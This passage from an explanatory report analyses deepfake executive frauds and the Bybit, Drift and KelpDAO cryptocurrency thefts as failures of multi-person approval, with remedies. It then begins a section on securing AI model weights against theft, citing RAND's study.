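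That May, another fake chief financial officer used much the same method. He sent a WhatsApp message to an employee of a trading company in Hong Kong, held a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes and got almost HK$4 million.

### The Ferrari executive's question

An executive at the carmaker Ferrari foiled a similar fraud in July 2024, Bloomberg reported. He received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a secret acquisition, but the number was unfamiliar. In a phone call that followed, the voice convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed that it sounded slightly mechanical. He asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days before, and the caller hung up.

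His question worked rather like the challenge a website sends to a security key, because he made it up on the spot and the answer was not on YouTube. At Arup, almost any question would have exposed the recording, but interrupting a meeting full of senior colleagues is much harder than questioning one odd voice on the phone.

Still, a company can't rely on personal questions, such as one about a book recommendation, to protect its payments. The Ferrari executive asked only because he was already suspicious, and a fraudster who had been reading Vigna's messages might have known the answer. An agreed code word, like a password, works for anyone who has heard it, so an impostor who tricks one executive into saying it can use it on the next. Calling back on a number on file is easier for the employee, who doesn't have to notice anything strange or think of a clever question. It resembles origin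 binding because the number comes from the company's records, not from the impostor.

### How convincing and how common

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that someone with "very little technical skill" can copy a voice, an image or even a video using freely available tools.

People are poor at detecting cloned voices and other deepfakes. In listening tests published in 2025 by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, participants mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. They recognized voices as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts people's accuracy at detecting deepfakes in general at 55–60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

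An employee who judges 60% of video calls correctly, whether real or fake, is not a useful detector of fakes. If one call in 1,000 is fake, then in 1,000 calls she will wrongly suspect about 400 real ones and still have a 40% chance of missing the fake. The Hong Kong police suggest asking the person on screen to turn their head and watching for glitches. That may catch a recording or a crude fake, but it is likely to work less well as the software improves. The police also advise checking any request for money with a phone call, which does not depend on the quality of the fake.

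It is much harder to say how common these frauds are. Chen and Hu cite Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, for a tenfold rise in deepfake cases in Hong Kong in the year to early 2024. The Hong Kong police, who began counting in 2023, had recorded three frauds involving deepfakes by the end of May 2024. Sumsub probably counts attempts that companies never report to the police, and some victims may not know or admit that a face was fake. The World Economic Forum's 2025 figure of 900% annual growth covers deepfake videos, which people also make for purposes other than defrauding companies.

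Attackers don't always need voice cloning. Clorox's account of its help-desk calls doesn't mention a cloned voice, and one would have been unnecessary because the agents did nothing to verify callers' identities.

### Do call-backs work?

Call-backs are standard advice. ThePrint, an Indian news site, lists safe words and calls to pre-verified numbers among the best practices emerging from company programmes. But no published trial seems to have counted how many frauds a call-back rule stops, the way Westbrook's team counted medication errors. The case for call-backs rests mainly on reasoning about how they work and on incidents like Arup's, in which contact with headquarters exposed the fraud after the money had gone.

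The hospital studies suggest that the main problem will be staff skipping the calls or making them badly. If a call exposes 95% of impostors but employees make it for only 80% of requests, the rule stops 76% of frauds. The fraudster will also try to get the employee to skip the call. He can stress secrecy, as the impostors at Arup and Ferrari did, or pick an employee who would hesitate to question the boss. To remove the employee's choice, a company can have its payment software hold any large transfer to a new account until a second person, who has not dealt with the requester, records a call to a number on file. The rule should have no exception for confidential deals or senior executives.

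A call-back also fails when the contact was an impostor from the beginning, because the number on file may be the impostor's own. North Korea's long deception of staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Drift involved this kind of false contact. Companies could measure for themselves how well call-backs work against impersonations of real colleagues by sending their finance staff urgent requests from a fake chief financial officer and counting how many people phone the real one before paying.

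## Bybit: three approvals of a transaction nobody could read

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange where customers trade and deposit digital currencies. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Three Bybit executives, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, had approved the transaction that gave the thieves access. They thought they were moving money between two of the company's own accounts.

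### Three signatures and a web page

A multi-signature wallet is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The program holds money and releases it only after enough of its registered signers have approved the same transaction, each with a private key (a secret number that produces the signature). *#2 Bybit Incident* (BlockSec, 2026) reports that Bybit's wallet required three signatures, and *Safenet* (Faraj, 2026) reports that there were six eligible signers. The wallet was "cold", meaning its keys stayed offline, and Bybit used it to top up a "hot" wallet connected to the internet. Because the cold wallet required three signatures, neither a thief with one stolen key nor a dishonest executive acting alone could empty it.

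The signers read each transaction on the website of Safe, which makes the wallet software. They then approved it on a Ledger, a device that holds the key and has its own small screen.

### From one developer's computer to every signer's screen

Safe had about 30 engineers, and a handful of them could change its live website, according to Stefan George, one of the software's original developers, in Weiss's *How North Korea cracked Bybit’s crypto safe to steal $1.5 billion* (2025). The attackers took over the computer of one of these engineers, probably through phishing, and used it to hijack the developer's open sessions in Amazon's cloud, where Safe kept the website's files. They worked to the developer's usual schedule to avoid notice, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025).

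Elastic's *Bit ByBit* dates the attackers' exploration of the cloud account to 5–17 February. By 19 February the live website contained their altered code, which an internet archive captured. Any visitor could load the code, but Sygnia, a security firm investigating for Bybit, found that it acted only on transactions from two addresses. One was Bybit's wallet and the other probably belonged to the attackers, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

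*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) gives the fullest technical account. When a Bybit signer tried to approve a transfer, the code saved a copy of the transfer's details and sent a different transaction to the signing device. After the signer approved that transaction, the code put the original details back next to the new signature, so the next signer opened a page that still described the original transfer.

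The signature no longer matched the details, and Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server accepted both anyway. Safe has since added a check that rejects such a mismatch. The check would have stopped this version of the attack, but attackers who controlled the page's code could instead have sent the server the malicious details and shown the signers false ones.

Anyone can submit a fully signed transaction to this kind of wallet, so the attackers submitted this one themselves. Two minutes after it went through, they restored the clean code on Safe's website. Zhou, at home in Singapore, learned of the theft from his chief financial officer about half an hour after approving the transaction.

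### How a delegatecall gives away a wallet

Bybit's wallet consisted of two programs. The first held the money and stored the address of the second, which contained the rules, including the requirement for three signatures. Whenever someone used the wallet, the first program looked up the stored address and ran whatever rules it found there.

A wallet can call an outside program in two ways. In an ordinary call, the wallet sends the program money or an instruction, and the program can change only its own records. In a delegatecall, the wallet runs the program's code as if it were the wallet's own, so that code can change the wallet's records.

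The attackers changed an ordinary call into a delegatecall to a program they had written. The program's one useful function had the same name and format as a standard token transfer, but it overwrote the address of the wallet's rules. The wallet checked the three signatures, found them valid and carried out the instruction. From then on it followed the attackers' rules, which let them withdraw everything without any signatures.

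The attackers took 401,347 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, worth about $1.1 billion. BlockSec lists four more withdrawals, three in tokens linked to ether and the last of about $90 in a dollar-linked token. Zhou had meant to move only 13,000 ether, according to *Safe Wallet responds to Bybit hack with major security improvements*. That is about 3% of the ether Bybit lost, so the amount shown on the web page did not limit the loss.

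### What the signers saw, and what they could have seen

Zhou said that Safe's page displayed the legitimate transfer. Rivas and colleagues infer the same from the attackers' code, though they call it an assumption.

It is less clear what appeared on the devices. The table compares the message the attackers sent for signing with an ordinary transfer of ether.

| Field | Ordinary transfer | Message the signers approved |
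|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | The attackers' program |
| Amount of ether | The sum to move | 0 |
| Attached instruction | None | A long string that decodes as a token transfer |
| Type of operation | 0 (call) | 1 (delegatecall) |

Some devices can display these fields one by one. Rivas and colleagues reproduced the malicious request on a Trezor, a rival to the Ledger, and the fields appeared, though the long string was not decoded. A device without this feature displays at most a hash, a short fingerprint of the message. Their pictures show what a signer could have seen on a suitable device, but they don't establish what Bybit's executives saw. Zhou later said that he could not fully verify the details on his Ledger.

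Andrew Fierman of the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis was more critical of the signers in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, saying that they approved without checking the full details on the device. Both accounts can be true, since the signers may not have looked closely and might not have learned much if they had.

Cyfrin, a security company, lists warning signs in the transaction, including the "1" for a delegatecall and a destination program only three days old. But the message did not show the program's age, and Bybit had legitimately used a delegatecall to move tokens on 14 January. A signer who remembered that transaction might have accepted the "1".

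Blind signing is approving a transaction without being able to read its real content. Citibank's approvers were in a similar position with the Revlon payment. At Bybit, no screen displayed anything like "replace the rules of this wallet".

### Safe's fault or Bybit's

Bybit announced that two outside firms had found no compromise of its systems, and that a Safe developer's stolen credentials had allowed the attacker to "totally deceive signers". Safe agreed that the attack came through a developer's machine, but stressed that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in its wallet programs or its website's source code (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025). This defence is narrow, because the website was not running that source code when Bybit's executives signed.

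Others asked why the signers had believed the page. Changpeng Zhao, former head of the rival exchange Binance, asked how the attackers got past several signers using Ledger devices, and whether it was blind signing. Charles Guillemet, an executive at Ledger, said Safe's free tool suited hobbyists better than exchanges holding billions, according to a *New York Times* article republished by the Oman Observer as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). Ledger sells a competing product to companies, and the signers had approved the theft on its devices.

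Safe failed, since one compromised account was enough to change what all its users saw. But Bybit had far more at stake and chose to rely on Safe's website to protect $1.5 billion. George told Weiss that the two companies had no formal business relationship, so Safe owed Bybit very little.

Bybit also had warnings. Thieves had already stolen $230 million from the exchange WazirX and $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital in similar ways. Zhou's team had noticed compatibility problems with Safe three or four months before the theft, and he admitted that "we should have upgraded and moved away from Safe", according to Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*.

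### Three people, one display

Sygnia found the altered code on every computer that Bybit used to start or sign the transaction. The attackers changed one web page that all three signers opened, so they didn't have to steal keys, bribe executives or invent a story for each signer. Requiring all six eligible signers would not have prevented this common-cause failure, because the other three would have opened the same page.

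Bybit's three-person rule also depended on the security of Safe's website, where one administrator's access was enough to replace the live code. The signers' browsers had no way to detect the change. Google's deployment check, by contrast, requires a second engineer's approval.

The Ledgers were separate from the web page and made by another company, and there is no sign that the attackers tampered with them. But the signers could not read the transaction on them, so they could not use the devices to check what the web page showed. In Google's three-factor authorization, which also uses a second device, the engineer can read the command on her phone before she approves it.

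A phone call among the executives would not have helped either. The Ethereum Foundation's *Multisig SOP*, a checklist for signers, includes a check that a coordinator has confirmed the transaction on a trusted channel. Bybit would have passed that check, because the company did want to make a transfer and the attackers changed the request only on its way to the device.

### Testing the remedies

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends dedicated, locked-down computers for signing. The security company assumed that the signers had used general-purpose machines, and it says some of its assumptions may be wrong. Locked-down computers are generally a good precaution, but they would not have stopped this theft, because they would have loaded the same altered page from Safe's real website.

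Its proposal for a second display is much better. The signer uses a separate computer to run a small program, from a different source, that calculates the hash of the intended transaction. She then compares it character by character with the hash on her signing device. At Bybit, the program would have produced the hash of a routine transfer, and the device would have displayed a different hash. The signer has to use the hash from the separate program, not one shown on the web page. GridPlus, which sells a competing device, points out that the altered page could have displayed a false hash to match the one on the Ledger.

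This takes several minutes per transaction, and few users, if any, do it routinely, according to Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025). The delay is a fair objection for someone spending $50, but Zhou's transfer was worth about $36 million, which justified fifteen minutes of Bybit executives' time. Even one careful signer could have prevented the theft if she could halt the transaction and not just decline to sign it.

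A second supplier can also fail. Before the Bybit theft, attackers had phished a former Ledger employee and stolen roughly $600,000 from Ledger's users, according to Blockworks' *Bybit attack shows ‘fundamental’ need for institutional-grade security*. Still, it is much harder for a thief to make two companies' displays show the same false transaction at the same time.

With readable signing, the device would show what a transaction does. Under the ERC-7730 standard, developers publish a file that describes each of their program's functions. The device uses this file to turn raw numbers into a sentence, such as Trail of Bits' example "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC".

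The attackers were unlikely to publish an honest description of their three-day-old program. Without one, a device might have reported an unknown program with full control of the wallet, which should alarm any signer. A cruder device might have relied on the function's name and displayed a transfer of zero tokens. That would still have looked odd to someone expecting to send 13,000 ether, but only if they read it. One participant in *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a discussion among Ethereum researchers, doubts that giving users a description to sign will fix the problem. The doubt seems reasonable, because signers would still have to check the description, and nurses in the hospital studies checked the very step that was wrong and passed it.

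An address allowlist, which limits where a wallet can send money, needs less attention from the signers. It works only if the wallet itself enforces it, since the attackers could have switched off a list enforced by the web page. It must also cover every program the wallet can call, not just the recipients of payments, because the malicious transaction sent no money. It changed the wallet's rules, and the new rules could have ignored the list for any later transfer.

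Rivas and colleagues suggest a service that checks each transaction against a fixed policy. A rule against unexpected delegatecalls would have caught the Bybit transaction, regardless of what the signers believed. But a service that only screened the transactions Bybit sent out would have missed it, because the attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves. The service must be able to block transactions, for example by controlling a signature that the wallet requires.

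Bybit already had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems struggle when an attacker gains access by deception, because the transactions can look normal. *The Bybit Incident* (Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that Check Point's own monitoring flagged the theft as critical in real time. By then the transaction was on the blockchain, where no bank could reverse it.

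The most fundamental remedy is to apply least privilege to the wallet itself by giving it fewer powers. Bybit's cold wallet mostly sent ether to another Bybit wallet, so it had little need to run arbitrary outside programs. Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler wallet, limited to transfers, could have done the same job and produced messages that people can read. With that change alone, the attackers could still have swapped in a transfer of all the ether to themselves, and the signers would have had to notice the wrong amount or address. Adding an allowlist inside the wallet would have prevented the attackers from sending the ether anywhere except to Bybit.

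### What Safe, wallet makers and Bybit have adopted

Safe's first changes were to its own website. On 26 February 2025 it started signing its software releases, which helps show where a release came from, though *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}* (2025) found remaining gaps in the process. By early March it had made ten changes to the interface, including one that displays the full raw transaction. That November Safe (2025) introduced Shield, which decodes transactions into readable form and offers an allowlist shared by all signers. It also lets customers enforce their own checks. A policy service from Hypernative (2025) became available inside Safe's interface the same month.

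These tools would make a mistake less likely, but signers who see the results only on Safe's page still rely on one display. Safe's answer is Safenet, a network of outside checkers that entered full operation in October 2026. According to the Safe Foundation, companies called sentinels examine each proposed transaction, and others called validators certify the result. A customer can install a guard in the wallet that refuses any transaction without a certificate. The Safe Foundation's *Safe Launches Safenet Beta, Giving SAFE Token a Role in Network Security* (2026) describes the test version, which already blocked unexpected delegatecalls and attempts to weaken the wallet's security settings.

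With the guard installed, Safenet should stop a repeat of the Bybit transaction even if every signer approves it. Without the guard, the wallet does not enforce the network's verdict. In the test version, owners could override a refusal by giving extra approval after a delay, and an attacker who controlled their screens might persuade them to do so. The validators are not fully independent of Safe or of each other. The original six included Safe Labs and Gnosis, the company that Safe was spun out of, and all of them apply the same rules. A plain transfer to the wrong address is harder to judge than a delegatecall, because the validators don't know where the signers meant to send the money.

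Wallet makers have focused on readable signing. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a group including Ledger, Trezor and MetaMask launched an open standard based on ERC-7730, with the slogan "What You See Is What You Sign". The Ethereum Foundation maintains the registry of descriptions. Anyone can submit one, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet maker decides which reviewers to trust. The reviews matter because a false description could mislead every signer whose device uses it.

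Coverage is still incomplete, because a Ledger shows a transaction from another company's wallet in readable form only if that company has an agreement with Ledger. In October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation was exploring "transaction assertions", conditions on a transaction's final outcome that the blockchain would enforce. For instance, a signer might require that the wallet's rules stay the same. But if the web page writes those conditions, an attacker who controls the page can leave them out.

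Bybit's own changes are harder to establish. Zhou expressed regret and said he should have paid more attention to this area. Soon after the theft, he announced that the company was moving another $3 billion and assured customers that this time the move was planned, but he did not say what the people approving it could see.

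## Drift and KelpDAO: quorums that were too small

Bybit's wallet required three signatures, more than either of the next two targets did. On 1 April 2026, a little over thirteen months after the Bybit theft, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading and lending platform where two approvals were enough to hand over control. On 18 April, thieves took about $292 million from KelpDAO, which relied on a single service to confirm transfers between blockchains. Investigators blame North Korea for both thefts but name a different group for each.

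### The trading firm at the conference

In autumn 2025, people claiming to work for a quantitative trading firm, which trades using mathematical models, approached Drift's contributors (the people who build and run it) at a major cryptocurrency conference. The Hacker News summarizes Drift's account of what followed. The supposed traders knew the platform well and had job histories and professional contacts that could pass a business check. They set up a Telegram group and discussed trading strategies for months. Between December and January, they opened an investment vault on Drift, filled in a form about their strategy and deposited more than $1 million. Contributors met them again at conferences in February and March.

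A call-back would only have reached the impostors. The million-dollar deposit must have been reassuring, since few fraudsters put up that much, but it was about 0.35% of what the thieves took.

Drift says the people its staff met were not North Korean nationals. In The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’*, Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, describes three go-betweens. People close to the investigation told his team that two of them probably didn't know what they were part of. If this second-hand account is right, even a skilled interviewer might have found nothing suspicious about those two.

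### From the first approval to the last withdrawal

Drift runs on the Solana blockchain. A five-member Security Council held its administrative powers, such as deciding which tokens customers could borrow against and how much they could withdraw. Any two members could approve a change. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the last three weeks from blockchain records and Drift's first timeline.

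| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The attackers begin creating a worthless token, CarbonVote, and later trade it with themselves at about $1 |
| 23 March | Four accounts for non-expiring approvals appear, two linked to council members and two under the attackers' control |
| 27 March | Drift changes a council member and moves to a new 2-of-5 wallet with no time lock, which cancels the earlier approvals |
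| 30 March | Another such account appears, linked to a member of the new council; the attackers apparently have two approvals again |
| 1 April, about 16:04 UTC | Drift makes a genuine test withdrawal from its insurance fund |
| 16:05 UTC | The attackers submit two pre-signed transactions and take over as administrator |
| Soon afterwards | They make 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes |

A Solana transaction normally includes a fingerprint of a recent block and expires within a few minutes if nobody submits it. For people who sign offline or want to submit later, Solana offers a durable nonce, a number in a separate account that replaces the fingerprint. The signed transaction then stays valid until someone with authority over that account changes the number, so a signer without that authority can't withdraw her approval.

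The attackers submitted their two transactions a couple of seconds apart. Once in control, they approved CarbonVote as collateral, switched to a price feed they controlled and raised the withdrawal limits. They then borrowed real assets against CarbonVote, a token that nobody else would have bought.

### Deceived signers or infected devices

The blockchain shows that two council members' keys had approved the takeover and when the attackers used those approvals, but not how the attackers got them.

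Two days after the theft, BlockSec concluded that the attackers had used phishing or misleading requests to sign. Four Pillars, a research firm, also blamed misrepresented transactions and found no leak of seed phrases, the word lists that can be used to rebuild a private key. Drift's fuller account, published a few days after the theft, pointed to malicious software. One contributor may have infected a computer by copying a code repository that the trading firm shared, supposedly to build a website for its vault. Another installed the firm's wallet app through TestFlight, Apple's service for testing unfinished apps.

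Drift describes both infections as suspected. The Hacker News' summary doesn't say whether those two contributors were also the two signers. The firm's Telegram messages and the malicious software disappeared around the time of the attack. This looks incriminating, but it also removed evidence that could have settled the question.

Both explanations could be true. Software on a signer's computer might have deceived the signer by displaying a harmless transaction and sending a different one for approval, as the altered Safe page did at Bybit. It might also have produced an approval that the signer never gave, which would not require deceiving the signer.

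Drift attributes the theft with medium confidence to UNC4736, a North Korean state group that researchers also call AppleJeus or Citrine Sleet. Drift traced money used to prepare the attack to the thieves who robbed Radiant Capital in 2024, and found that the false identities overlapped with earlier North Korean ones.

### What the missing controls would have done

The value of some controls depends on how the attackers got the approvals. The table uses a one-hour expiry and a 48-hour time lock as examples.

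| Control | If they deceived the signers | If they controlled the signers' devices |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 quorum | They must deceive a third member | They must infect a third device |
| Approvals that expire after an hour | They must deceive both members within the hour | Little help if they control both devices at once |
| 48-hour time lock with a veto | Any member who notices can cancel | Any member with a clean device can cancel |
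| Computers used only for signing | No help | Blocks the suspected repository route; a separate signing phone would block the app |

Requiring a third approval would have made the theft harder, as the 2-of-5 calculation in the first section suggests. But that calculation assumed independent signers, and these attackers had relationships with several of Drift's contributors. They had also replaced their cancelled approvals within three days. Getting a third might have taken them a few more weeks of meetings.

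Those three days also tested, by accident, how attackers respond when approvals expire. The move to a new wallet cancelled all the approvals the attackers had collected, and they collected them again. BlockSec suggests that the move may have helped them, because council members were expecting administrative requests. Expiry would still have forced the attackers to get both approvals at nearly the same time and use them immediately, which is harder than collecting signatures whenever a member is careless.

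The time lock would have helped most, because it works regardless of how the attackers got the approvals. A 48-hour delay would have postponed the takeover to 3 April and left the pending transfer of control to an unknown address publicly visible until then. Any single member should be able to cancel a pending change, since gathering a quorum takes time. But an attacker who controls one member could then block every repair, so the rest of the council needs a way to overrule or remove that member.

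Drift would also have needed someone to watch for pending changes. QuillAudits, which sells security audits, argues that monitoring could have flagged the unusual accounts linked to council members days before the theft. The first of these accounts were visible for nine days. Without a time lock, an alert at the moment of takeover would have left staff only minutes to understand the attack and stop it.

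Delaying every administrative action would also be dangerous, because a platform under attack has to be able to stop withdrawals immediately. Drift could have let its council pause trading or lower a limit at once, and delayed only the changes that loosened a safeguard or transferred control. Changes to the time lock also have to be delayed, or the attackers would remove it in their first transaction.

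### One verifier for KelpDAO's bridge

KelpDAO takes deposits of ether, earns a return on them, and gives depositors a token called rsETH as a receipt. People use rsETH on more than 16 blockchains besides Ethereum. One blockchain can't read another's records, so KelpDAO used a bridge that locked rsETH on Ethereum and created the same number of tokens on the other chain. When someone moved tokens back, the bridge destroyed them on that chain and released the originals on Ethereum.

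Before releasing anything, the program on Ethereum needed evidence that the other tokens were gone. LayerZero, the company that supplies software for these messages, lets each application choose its verifiers, which are services that read the first blockchain and sign a statement that a message is genuine. Kelp's bridge required only one verifier for messages from the Unichain blockchain, and LayerZero ran it.

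On 18 April that verifier confirmed a message that Kelp's bridge had destroyed 116,500 rsETH on Unichain. Hypernative's *The KelpDAO Observation-Layer Exploit* (2026) found that only about 49 existed there. The message carried the serial number 308, while Unichain's records stopped at 307, according to Rekt's *KelpDao*. The bridge still released the tokens because it required only that verifier's approval.

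LayerZero (2026) published its full report a month later. On 6 March, one of its developers had copied a malicious code repository with "candidate" in its name, perhaps because the attackers were posing as recruiters. The repository installed software that stole the developer's session keys, which keep a user logged in. LayerZero required multi-factor login, but the developer had already completed it for the stolen sessions. A thief could therefore use them until the next check, which is also possible under NIST's tenet on access per session.

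From 30 March, the attackers used the sessions to explore LayerZero's cloud. Between 16 and 18 April they altered two of the nodes, the servers from which the verifier read blockchain data. The altered nodes returned forged data to the verifier and correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. The verifier also used an outside provider, so at 16:30 UTC on 18 April the attackers flooded that provider with traffic. The verifier then fell back on the two altered nodes, and by 17:35 the attackers had taken the tokens.

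LayerZero's investigation found that the theft began with a malicious repository. Rekt had earlier taken the theft as a sign that hackers might no longer need to deceive people, since nobody seemed to have fallen for a phishing email or a malicious repository.

Kelp paused its contracts about 46 minutes after the theft. That was too late to stop the first forged message, but Kelp's response stopped a second one for 40,000 rsETH, worth about $95 million. The security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant attribute the attack to North Korea with high confidence and, with only medium confidence, to UNC4899. LayerZero says this group, also called TraderTraitor, attacked Safe before the Bybit theft.

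### Three signers reading the same false data

LayerZero's verifier had its own quorum, in which any two of three signing servers could approve a message. Hypernative found that two had signed the forged one. LayerZero says the attackers did not steal the signing keys. The servers signed the forged message because they had read false data, so requiring all three signatures would probably not have helped.

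The two corrupted nodes ran in separate regions, and LayerZero said in its first statement that they had no direct connection to each other. That separation protects against a power cut in one data centre, but the attacker had a developer's login that could be used to reach both nodes.

The same thing can happen to verifiers run by different companies. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that attackers corrupt a given set of data sources. Two verifiers with separate, independently protected sources would have a 0.04% chance (0.02 × 0.02) of both being wrong. If they read the same sources, the chance stays at 2%, however many verifiers there are. OpenZeppelin, a security company, says that two independent verifiers would have made the attack ineffective, which is right as long as the second doesn't get its data from the first one's nodes.

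The verifier could also have stopped signing when it lost its outside source. Customers would have waited an hour or two for their transfers, but the attackers could not have used an outage to get approval.

A daily cap on transfers could have limited the loss from Kelp's bridge without any information from Unichain. Hypernative calculates that the forged transfer was 327 times larger than the largest the bridge had previously received, so the earlier record was about 356 rsETH. A daily cap of ten times that record would have held the loss to about $9 million, assuming Kelp still paused the bridge the same day. Hypernative sells this kind of protection, but the calculation doesn't depend on its product.

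### Who approved the setting

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, blamed Kelp. It said that LayerZero had consistently recommended using several verifiers, that Kelp had chosen to use one despite this advice, and that LayerZero's protocol had "functioned exactly as intended".

Kelp replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default, and that the defaults had been "affirmatively confirmed" as appropriate when Kelp expanded to other chains. It published a longer memo on 5 May. According to CoinDesk's *Kelp claims that LayerZero approved the setup it blamed* (2026), Kelp said LayerZero's staff had reviewed its settings over more than two and a half years and eight discussions without warning it. But Kelp had earlier said it began using LayerZero in January 2024, only 27 months before the theft.

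The memo included a screenshot in which a LayerZero employee appears to write "No problem on using defaults either". CoinDesk could not authenticate it. If it is real, the employee approved the defaults but did not say how many verifiers they included. LayerZero told CoinDesk that the defaults on almost all routes used several verifiers, and that its single-verifier templates pointed to a dummy that rejects every message until the developer chooses a proper setting. But CoinDesk found that LayerZero's quick-start guide and example code listed LayerZero's own verifier as the only one required.

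Kelp's choice was common. In *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, yyctrader reports that about 47% of LayerZero's 2,665 active application contracts accepted one verifier, another 45% required two, and only about 5% required three or more. Sujith Somraaj, a security researcher, says he had reported the same attack pattern to LayerZero's bug bounty programme and that the company rejected the report. LayerZero replied that the programme doesn't cover how customers configure their applications.

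On 8 May, LayerZero (2026) changed its position and apologized. It said "we made a mistake" by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, and admitted that it had not tracked what the verifier was protecting. OAK Research's *KelpDAO Hack* (2026) had already held both companies responsible, which seems fair because Kelp relied on one verifier to protect hundreds of millions of dollars and LayerZero was willing to be that verifier.

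### When Kelp lowered it

LayerZero told CoinDesk that Kelp had started with several verifiers and "manually downgraded" to one. LayerZero's May report describes a change from 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 but gives no date, and its attack timeline, which starts on 6 March, omits the change. Kelp says it accepted a default, and its account includes no downgrade. According to Unchained, the researcher Banteg said he could not prove which setting Kelp had first deployed.

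The best evidence on the date comes from Aave, a lending platform that accepted rsETH as collateral. OAK Research reports that in February 2025, while Aave's members were discussing whether to accept rsETH on two more blockchains, the technical firm BGD Labs warned about relying on a single verifier. This suggests that Kelp was already using one verifier 14 months before the theft. Aave went ahead despite the warning. The thieves later borrowed against stolen rsETH on Aave, leaving an estimated $124 million to $230 million in bad debt, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026).

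The accounts may conflict partly because they describe different routes. LayerZero's settings apply separately to each pair of blockchains and each direction, and Aave's discussion was about Arbitrum and Base, not Unichain. Kelp could have used two verifiers on one route and a single default verifier on another. LayerZero could help settle the question by publishing the transaction that lowered the verifier setting on the Unichain route.

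### Who may lower a quorum

LayerZero's report describes the account that could change Kelp's bridge verifiers, including how many there were, as an ordinary one controlled by a single private key. Kelp protected its main contracts much better. Changing them required six of eight approvals and a ten-day delay, according to the data site Staking Rewards, and KernelDAO's *Upgrades* lists the same delay for an upgrade in January 2026.

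There is no sign that the attackers stole this key, and they didn't need it because the bridge already relied on only one verifier. But adding verifiers would not have protected Kelp from someone who did steal the key, because the thief could have replaced them all with one he ran himself.

Lowering a quorum should therefore require at least as many approvals as the current quorum, followed by a delay in which people can object. Raising it can take effect immediately. LayerZero now advises customers to put several independent signers in charge of their verifier settings.

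Customers who keep the default settings depend on LayerZero's wallet, because its signers can change those defaults. In its apology, LayerZero announced that this wallet would go from 3-of-5 to 7-of-10. It also disclosed that one signer had used the company's signing device for a personal trade three and a half years earlier. LayerZero removed that signer and installed software on each device to look for unusual activity. It advises customers to set their configurations explicitly so that changes to the defaults can't affect them.

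### LayerZero's new rules

LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for any route that requires only its signature. Customers can still rely on another company's verifier alone, because the protocol enforces whatever they choose. In early May, the documentation for at least two blockchains, Dinari and Skale, still listed LayerZero's verifier as the only one available.

Most routes are moving to a default of five required verifiers, with a minimum of three. When all five are required, any one of them can hold up a transfer. If each works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five are available about 95% of the time. This seems acceptable for a bridge, because a late transfer does far less harm than a forged one.

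Larger human quorums can also act quickly enough to be useful. Two days after the KelpDAO theft, nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's Security Council voted to move about $74 million in ether out of the thieves' reach, according to Rekt. Some users objected that no council should have the power to seize funds.

LayerZero now requires more than one person to review a change that would widen someone's access, and it checks the device on every administrative request instead of only at login. The verifier must also compare several data sources from different providers, hosting environments and regions. LayerZero is writing a second version of the verifier's software and will require both versions to agree. This guards against a fault in one version, but both would produce the same wrong answer if they read the same corrupted nodes.

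Kelp has left LayerZero for a rival service from Chainlink. The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit* (2026) reports that this service requires 16 independent operators to validate each transfer. The added safety depends on how many of those operators get their data from the same source.

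## AI companies: keeping model weights from their own staff

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Copying them leaves the originals in place, so an AI company might never learn of a theft. Bybit's chief executive, by contrast, learned that his company's wallet was empty about half an hour after he approved the transaction that drained it. A thief can run the copied model on rented computers without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and the developer has no way to take the copy back.

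### A few terabytes that many people need

The US research organization RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to prevent the theft of model weights. The study cites estimates that OpenAI spent $78 million training GPT-4 and Google spent nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

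A model's valuable weights fit in a few terabytes, small enough for a pocket-sized drive but large compared with most secrets. RAND considers weights easier to protect than architecture (the design of the model's structure), partly because an engineer could memorize the architecture but not a trillion numbers.

The Air Force can lock a launch authenticator in a safe for years, but an AI company needs its weights all the time to run its product. Servers read them to answer customers, and researchers modify them or examine them to learn how the model works. According to RAND, popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings gives its users full access to the weights.

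### Five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each level should stop. It ties the first four to stages in a zero-trust maturity model from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

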